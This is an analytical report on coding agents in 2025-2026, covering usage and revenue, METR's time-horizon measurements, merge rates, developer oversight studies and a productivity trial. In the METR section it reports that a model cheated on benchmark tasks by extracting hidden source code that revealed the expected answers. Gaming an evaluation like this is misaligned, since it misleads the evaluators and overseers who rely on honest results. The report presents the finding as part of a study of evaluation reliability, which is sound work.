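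The rise from 5 million to 20 million is not all growth in coding, because the later figures include ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. In August the head of Codex attributed the 20 million to Codex, but internal data obtained by the broadcaster CNBC showed about the same number for coding and work agents combined, as Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) explains.

Anthropic had not said how many people use Claude Code when ITPro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help ‘fuel’ frontier AI research* appeared in February, but it did disclose revenue. On 12 February, Claude Code's run rate (current sales projected over a full year) was above $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year. Business customers accounted for over half of it. Buntz gives the same figure for May, when it was three months out of date. Huxiu puts the run rate above $14 billion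 in June but names no source.

Anthropic's company-wide revenue run rate is better documented. It rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to CNA's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes its figure from a filing with the US financial regulator. These totals cover everything Anthropic sells, including models that other companies build into their own coding tools.

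Cursor's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in February 2026 to $3 billion by the end of April, according to Bloomberg figures in The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. In April Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI two months earlier, offered either to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for a partnership, according to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Cursor In $60 Billion All-Stock Deal*. On 16 June, Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* that the purchase had become a binding agreement. SpaceX agreed to pay about 20 times Cursor's annualised revenue, in its own shares, and the companies expected to complete the deal in the third quarter. The Decoder prematurely wrote in June that SpaceX had "formally closed" it.

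Cursor was short of computing power, and SpaceX has a lot of it. SpaceX told investors that the requests and design decisions of Cursor's users could help improve its AI models. A popular coding agent can therefore contribute to AI R&D through the data it collects, even if no AI researcher uses it.

### Better models, better products or lower prices?

Better models are the most likely reason competing agents all became useful around the same time. The harness, the software around the model, mattered a great deal in 2024, when SWE-agent's loop raised the same model's score about tenfold. By 2026 the hundred-line Mini-SWE-Agent scored in the same range as far larger harnesses, which suggests that models now depend less on the harness.

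Model quality explains much less about which products grew. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the highest score on both benchmarks in the November table, yet Codex had only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026. Huxiu blames much of the slow start on the product, which worked poorly on Windows and lagged behind Claude Code in basic features. OpenAI launched a desktop app on 2 February, which people downloaded more than a million times in the first week. LatestLY's *OpenAI Codex Users More Than Tripled Since Beginning of 2026* reports that the number of users at first grew by 60% a week. OpenAI also released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in the same week as the app, so the app may not explain all of the growth.

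Cursor is a better test. It relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which its competitors could also buy, so the editor itself and how the company sold it must account for a good deal of its revenue.

The surge in Codex use in July 2026 had several possible causes. On 9 July OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work. It also lifted a cap on subscribers' usage in any five hours, and reset everyone's limits when the number of users reached 8 million. Within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for its model Claude Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by half. Anthropic evidently thought that some customers would switch over price and limits alone.

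Pricing also makes revenue a poor guide to how well agents work. A customer who pays by the token pays more when an agent needs three attempts than when it succeeds on the first. Customers may also have been paying less than the full cost of the service. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026, though part of that money went toward developing new models.

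## How long a task can an agent complete on its own?

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the best-known attempt to measure how much a coding agent can do before someone has to step in. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

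### How METR measures it

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

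The agent then attempts each task six times, with a limit on time and tokens. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half for any *b*. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve depends on the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Each doubling of that time, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen, therefore divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2^*b*.

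Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, makes a good historical example because METR published horizons for it at two success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives them as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% requires (*t*/*h*)^*b* to equal one quarter, so

*b* = ln(1/4) / ln(27/289) ≈ 0.58

With this value, the odds of success fall by a third each time the task gets twice as long. The formula then gives a success rate for any length:

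| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Opus 4.5 had some chance of completing tasks that take a person more than two working days, but it failed nearly three in ten of the one-hour tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and a poor measure of reliability, which has been the main weakness of language models. This seems a fair warning about the 50% figure. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success but only an hour and a half for 80%. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, however, so the choice of threshold affects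 the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate.

Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which is not a credible estimate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could determine the result.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR looked at GPT-5's attempts at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on seven tasks out of eight, on average. But because GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks, more attempts would not raise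 the share it solves much above two thirds.

### From 30 seconds to 12 hours

Most of these estimates come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The estimate for Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
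| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes signs of a faster pace from 2024, with a doubling about every four months. The table fits the faster pace. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew eighteenfold in fourteen months, doubling about every three and a half months, although this rate depends a lot on which two models are compared.

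Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people and that they were a biased sample. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, gives some idea of how much this matters. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis,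 because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the times for long tasks too short relative to the others. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

A tenfold increase in task length may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from the data and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress between GPT-4 and o1 somewhat less impressive, since it fell largely within the flat range. It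 doesn't explain the faster growth since then, which took place where longer tasks are harder.

### When the tasks ran out

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which left few tasks to show its upper limit, and METR's 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. Long tasks are also more likely than short ones to have a human time that was guessed instead of measured. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated within weeks of its release.

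In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos Preview may well have been far ahead of Opus 4.6, but METR couldn't measure how far with these tasks.

Cheating then made the estimates even less certain. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also tried two other ways of scoring them:

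| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The last is too high as a measure of useful work, because it counts stolen answers as successes. GPT-5.6 Sol's real ability must lie between them, but that range is too wide to tell whether the trend was continuing.

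METR has since turned to harder and more varied tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In another, Claude rated the quality of conceptual arguments.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Some of the new tasks would, by METR's estimate, take people far longer than anything in the old set, and others are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement than on coding. For instance, when asked to design new tests of AI, they produced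 none that METR's staff considered useful. Summarising a model's abilities as a single number of hours was easier to defend when a program could score every task.

METR has also tried measuring in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person get the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the AI gets more improvement for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, where METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, which by the same estimate would have taken a person about 24 hours. The models started from a version that people had already improved 78 times, so the easy gains were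 gone. Even so, an agent can match a day or more of human work and still cost more than a person would.

### What the hours mean

The time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for 12 hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. But an agent might also run all night on a task that a person would finish in a morning.

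The task must also be a single, connected piece of work. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem and the next step depends on what the agent has already tried. Errors can accumulate over such a task, unlike over a set of separate problems.

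The human times are for people new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who wrote the program might need only twenty minutes, because they would already know where to look. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do an experienced employee's full day of work.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, the instructions are clear and a program can score the result. Witkin points to other differences that METR itself lists: the tasks involve no other people or agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones, so the task lengths measured on the benchmark don't carry over directly to office work. But the benchmark must measure something useful, because the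 models that score well on it are also the ones that programmers began to trust with bigger jobs. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates projected from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because the companies' times assume an expert in the field, who can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer METR's times assume. Even a tenfold difference would still leave real work three or four times harder for agents than the benchmark implies. The comparison is rough because the longer estimates are extrapolated from a capability index, not measured directly.

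### Passing the tests and getting merged

In late 2025, the best models scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that software project maintainers had reviewed test-passing changes by recent agents on this benchmark and would not have merged roughly half of them.

If the same proportion held for a model that passes 80% of the tests, only about 40% of its changes would be good enough to merge. A change that passes may still contain errors that the tests miss, or be written in a way that the next programmer can't follow. The maintainers' verdicts don't show the limit of what agents can do, though. A human programmer whose change is rejected normally gets comments and tries again, and METR notes that feedback or better instructions might have made some of the agents' changes acceptable.

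SWE-bench Verified has therefore become less useful, because scores near the top leave little room to tell good models apart and a high score doesn't guarantee work that a project would accept. FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark, addresses the second problem by measuring whether a maintainer would merge the change. This is closer to what a company needs to know before it hands over a task, but it depends on human standards that differ between projects, whereas two graders can agree on whether a change passes a test.

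### Crashing waves or a rising tide?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of a task matters much less across ordinary office work than METR's curve suggests. The group, based at MIT, had over 40 language models respond to more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the O\*NET database. People with experience of each job rated the responses from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would find the response at least minimally sufficient without edits.

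In the MIT data, success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. Starting from the average success rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the rate to about 52%. On the curve for Opus 4.5, the same increase would lower it to 28%. The value of *b* in METR's formula is about 0.13 for the MIT data and 0.58 for Opus 4.5.

Mertens and colleagues describe METR's picture as a crashing wave, in which AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. Their own picture is a rising tide, in which performance improves on short and long tasks together. They estimate that frontier models' success rate on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

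The MIT study also estimates that the length of task at a given success rate doubles every 3.8 months. This is close to METR's estimate, but a doubling means much less when success falls so slowly as tasks get longer. Making a task twice as long lowers success from 50% to about 48% in the MIT data, compared with 40% for Opus 4.5. The two studies could therefore report the same doubling time even if success at any given length were rising four times as fast in one as in the other.

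The kind of work probably explains much of the difference in slope. A manager may accept a report with a weak paragraph, but one wrong line can make a whole program fail. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may be steeper when more steps depend on earlier ones, and they found much steeper slopes in some groups of jobs than in others. The way they measured length may also explain some of the difference. Their raters estimated how long each task would take instead of being timed, and errors in those estimates would flatten the curve even if length mattered a lot.

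The steeper curve seems to fit AI research better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' October success rate at 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks twice as long, a drop close to what METR's curve predicts.

METR's results imply a more gradual change than "crashing wave" suggests. With the slope for Opus 4.5 and a time horizon that doubles every four months, average success on tasks of a given length would take about three and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%. GPT-5 always failed many tasks and always completed many others, which suggests that success on an individual task can rise much faster than this average. An engineer who gives agents the same kind of job every month could see them fail for a year and then succeed almost every time, while average success on jobs of that length rose only gradually.

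## Are engineers and researchers handing over larger pieces of work?

Outside AI companies' research departments, some people seem to be handing agents much larger pieces of work than they did in 2025. They tend to be experienced users or people starting new projects. The typical request has grown much less, and when working on software that a business depends on, many developers still delegate small tasks and check the results closely.

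A "larger piece of work" can mean at least four things, which don't always go together. The table compares two requests that the sports club might make, with invented numbers:

| Measure | "Rename this field in all 300 files" | "Build a page where members can book a court" |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Agent's running time | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Agent's actions between the user's messages | 300 | 30, because it stops to ask about prices and opening hours |
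| Breadth of the request | Narrow: one rule, with nothing to decide | Broad: the agent chooses most of the design |

The renaming job is larger if we count actions, but the booking page is larger by every other measure. METR's time horizon is based on how long a person would need. Companies that sell agents more often report running time and actions, since their software can log both automatically. Running time is the least reliable of the four measures because it can fall even while people delegate more, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

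### What people ask Claude Code to do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read the transcripts and classified each session by the kind of work, the user's expertise, who made which decisions and whether the session succeeded. Anthropic compared some labels with automatic logs. For example, the logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or modifying code. Labels such as who made a decision are harder to check.

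People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. These are averages over seven months, so they don't show whether this division of work is changing.

A typical session had about four exchanges. Claude took about 10 actions on average after each user message, though sometimes more than 100. It took about 16 actions per message when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with about 8 when users made most of the execution decisions.

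Users who knew more about the task got more work out of each message. Expertise here means knowledge of the task rather than a job title, so an accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. A message from a novice typically set off 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in what novices and experts work on. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 40% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

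Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a success as verified if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and users with at least intermediate expertise in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures may somewhat overstate experts' advantage, because the model judged expertise from the same transcript as success, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well could therefore make its user look more expert.

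Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. People can therefore now hand over programming they could not have done themselves, and none of the four measures captures this growth in delegation.

The study's best evidence on the size of tasks is an estimate of what each one would cost on a freelance marketplace, based on real job postings. The estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months. Value rose by about 43% for building tasks and 32% for fixing tasks, so a shift towards more expensive kinds of work doesn't explain the whole increase. Anthropic calls the estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time. A task can also have a higher price because it needs a rarer skill, not because it takes more hours.

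Even so, 25% is small compared with the growth in agents' abilities. METR's time horizon roughly quadrupled between August 2025 and February 2026, and most users evidently didn't start asking for jobs four times as large. However, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share devoted to running software, analysing data and writing documents rose.

The study probably understates the largest delegations. It leaves out sessions in which no person takes part, such as those another program starts. Anthropic says sessions without a person make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity.

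### Longer runs for a few users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and had barely changed in several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. One run in a thousand lasts longer than the 99.9th percentile, so someone who sends 50 messages a day would see about one such run a month.

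The long runs grew steadily and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the growth came partly from users learning to trust the agent with more ambitious work, and not only from better models. It concludes that people were giving models less freedom than the models could handle. This seems plausible, but the comparison with METR's results doesn't establish it, because an agent can work faster than a person and so finish a large task in a short run.

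People who had completed 750 Claude Code sessions automatically approved its actions in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started intervening when something went wrong. But people who reach 750 sessions in a few months may have been more trusting from the start, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Newer approval rates would also be hard to compare with these, because Claude Code asked for approval by default when these were measured and now starts most sessions in auto mode.

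### Traces on GitHub

Many coding agents leave marks on the projects they work on, such as an instruction file or a line naming the agent as co-author of a change. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched about 128,000 GitHub projects for these marks. Their follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), added about 13,000 projects started since the end of August 2025. The table also includes an earlier estimate by Robbes and colleagues.

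| Date of data | Projects | Share with traces of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | GitHub projects overall | 15% to 19% |
| 21 February 2026 | Older projects | 22% to 29% |
| Early April 2026 | Older projects | 26% to 33% |
| Early April 2026 | Projects started since the end of August 2025 | 72% to 76% |

These figures may be too low, since users can turn most of the marks off. They are also a poor measure of the size of the work, because a project counts if it has a single instruction file. The share of changes that agents helped to write is a better measure. Among projects with agent files, agents had helped with more than a fifth of the changes in 42% of the new projects and 20% of the older ones. New projects therefore differ from older ones in how much work people give to agents, as well as in whether they use them. Part of this difference arises because many of the new projects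 are tools for AI agents, whose makers were likely to use agents.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had made by 22 June 2025. Codex made 90% of them, although its cloud version had come out only five weeks earlier. *AIDev* (2026), an enlarged version of the data set, has 932,791 pull requests up to 1 August, so the total doubled in less than six weeks.

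Agents worked quickly, with half of GitHub Copilot's jobs taking less than 13 minutes. One developer submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, almost as many as the 176 they had written without an agent in three years. But the agents' changes were simpler than human ones and altered the structure of the code less often. In mid-2025, agents mostly increased the number of tasks people delegated and did not obviously increase their size.

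Projects also turned down agents' work more often. Li and colleagues compared acceptance rates in popular projects:

| Author of the pull request | Accepted | Number of pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | About 6,600 |
| Codex | 65.3% | 2,686 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 101 |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 144 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2,729 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 1,462 |

The samples for Claude Code and Cursor are too small to rank them against Devin. Agents did best on documentation, where projects accepted 88.6% of Codex's pull requests and 76.5% of those written by people.

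Agents' pull requests can have a lower acceptance rate for reasons other than code quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agents and people in the same five projects, which merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's. Almost all the agent requests came from Devin. Another person approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's, a much smaller gap. The rest of the difference in merge rates, roughly half, arose because human authors could often merge their own work without approval. In one project, Airbyte, human authors merged 136 of their 145 requests that nobody else had approved, while only 8 of 97 unapproved agent requests were merged.

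Agents' merge rates have not clearly improved over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that they went up and down across four quarters, with a high of 68.2%, while the human rate stayed near 85%. This is weak evidence against the idea that people are handing over larger pieces of work, because merge rates could stay flat if people gave agents harder jobs as the agents improved.

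People began to check more of the agent work they merged. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share was approaching the rate of about 14% for human pull requests. But agents' work gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

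### Small tasks and close supervision

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. For business-critical software, the developers usually delegated only small, bounded tasks. One said the agent typically ran for a "few dozen seconds to a minute", which is close to the median in Anthropic's logs. Another let agents run for 20 to 25 minutes on prototypes, and a heavy user let them run for 15 to 20 minutes.

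The developers kept tasks small on purpose. A small task involves fewer files, leaves the agent fewer decisions to get wrong, and produces a change that a person can test separately. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. For prototypes, some of the developers let agents work freely, since nobody would have to maintain the result. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, probably because most tasks ended too soon for watching to be worthwhile.

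*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers from 203 developers who use coding agents, collected in August and September 2026. It found that 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. They stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they had asked for. About half gave agents a high degree of autonomy on testing and documentation, but only 34% did so on planning.

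How much autonomy developers gave agents depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2%. The other 70% includes cases where one developer trusts an agent with testing and another trusts it with design, along with errors in the ratings. So developers probably don't hand over a standard amount of work, even for a single kind of task.

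Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully did not always check its actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a risky command or opening a sensitive file, without looking closely. That was not significantly different from the 67% of other developers who did so. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without looking closely.

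Most respondents (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, though this doesn't show that delegation saves time. Still, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The survey isn't representative, because the researchers recruited volunteers online and removed nearly two thirds of the submissions as incomplete, duplicate, rushed or otherwise suspect.

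Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes. Several made broad requests, such as building a website that analyses a player's chess mistakes or moving a blog to a new database. The study divides supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand and updating reusable instructions. In online discussions, the researchers found developers who put more effort into the initial plan, had other agents review the work, and turned advice they kept repeating into permanent instructions. These habits mean a person has to send fewer messages during a task, so an agent can run for a long time without interruption and still take a lot of effort to supervise. The participants chose tasks they could share and fit into a short session,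 which probably left out most confidential work on production software.

### How both findings can be true

Part of the difference comes from the kind of software. If a prototype of the booking page fails, its author loses an afternoon. A mistake in the working system could charge hundreds of members twice, and each change has to fit code that other people wrote years ago. GitHub's new projects include many prototypes, while the Microsoft interviews include many cases of work on existing systems.

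Heavy users also differ from average ones, and rapid growth in the number of users can hide what heavy users do. Suppose existing users increase their typical request from 10 minutes of work to 15, while an equal number of newcomers start with 5-minute requests. The average stays at 10 minutes, even though every existing user now delegates 50% more work per request. Claude Code was gaining users about this fast in early 2026, so we might see a stable median even if individual users were delegating more.

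The Microsoft interviews were published in June 2026 but took place in July and August 2025, before the models that many programmers credit with making agents useful, so they are poor evidence of how large a task developers would delegate now. But in the 2026 survey, close supervision was still common, so the newer models had not removed the need for it.

Developers can also hand over a large job in small pieces. Someone who splits a new feature into 20 tasks and reviews each one still decides how the pieces fit together, but has delegated most of the programming. In a usage log, this work appears as 20 short runs.

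### Rewriting scientific software

Some of the clearest examples of large delegated jobs come from researchers outside AI. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, July 2026) describes eight projects, most of them in biology, in which scientists used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite research software. The report is a collaboration between OpenAI and outside researchers.

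Some of the jobs were large. One team had agents rebuild STAR, a widely used program that matches fragments of genetic code to their place in a genome. The original had more than 20,000 lines, and nobody was actively maintaining it. On 10,000 yeast fragments, the new version agreed with STAR more than 99.8% of the time. Another team changed nearly 10,000 lines across about 130 files to move MHCflurry, an immunology program, to a newer software library. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, an attempt at the same move had failed in early 2025, and one of its developers credits the later success to better models. This is only one case, but it lets us compare the same job at two dates, which the usage studies don't.

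The biggest gains were in how fast the finished programs ran:

| Project | What the agents did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| RustQC | Combined 15 quality-control tools in one program | More than 60 times faster |
| HelixForge | Rewrote a tool for inserting known mutations into genetic data | 59.6 times faster |
| HI.SIM | Made small changes to a program that simulates genetic data | 31% less running time |
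| hifiasm | Sped up parts of a program that assembles genomes | 15% less running time on real human data |

These numbers compare how long the software takes to run, so they don't mean that the scientists worked 60 times faster. The RustQC comparison adds up the times of the original tools as if they ran one after another, for a total of 15 hours 34 minutes, compared with just under 15 minutes for the replacement. HelixForge moved the work to a graphics processor, a chip that performs many calculations at once, so its speedup isn't due to better code alone.

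Agents could not reliably tell whether their programs were scientifically correct. In seven of the eight projects, people defined what counted as a correct result and decided whether the program had achieved it. Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, called agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss", according to The Decoder. He built a separate set of checks and never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work.

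Errors in bayesm, a statistics package, show why the agent's work needed checking. While adding a new method, the agent inverted a control parameter, so the program used one divided by the intended value. A separate bug affected the calculation, and the researchers found it only by running the method on thousands of artificial data sets for which they knew the answers. The output had given little sign of a problem. The checks could also be wrong. In HelixForge, a faulty check reported a problem that didn't exist, and the agent changed the program to fix it.

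HI.SIM was the exception. After the first prompt, the agent needed almost no help and wrote its own tests. It could do so because the new program's output had to match the old program's byte for byte, which a computer can check and which requires no knowledge of biology.

The eight projects are a selected group, and successful projects are more likely to appear in such a report than abandoned ones. The scientists themselves reported most of the results after the work was done. Most of the jobs had an older program to compare with, which made it practical to hand over thousands of lines at once. In bayesm, the straightforward rewrite matched the original within the limits the researchers had set in advance, and the serious errors appeared in the new methods the agent added.

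## Does delegating to agents make people more productive?

Handing a job to an agent saves time only if writing the request, waiting and checking the result take less time than doing the job by hand. In early 2025, AI made one group of experienced programmers slower, although they believed it had made them faster. Most evidence from 2026 suggests that agents make people more productive, but probably by less than users report.

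### Slower with AI in early 2025

METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, using the AI tools of February to June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in open-source projects they already worked on. The jobs took about two hours on average. For each one, METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI, with equal odds. Because the programmers had defined the jobs in advance, AI couldn't appear to help just by making the code longer or splitting one change into several.

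When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool, or none. They mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Jobs took 19% longer with AI, so the programmers got through about 16% less work per hour. They had predicted AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

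The programmers misjudged the overall effect even though they had recorded the time for each job themselves. This is an easy mistake to make, because nobody does the same job both ways, so people have to imagine the comparison.

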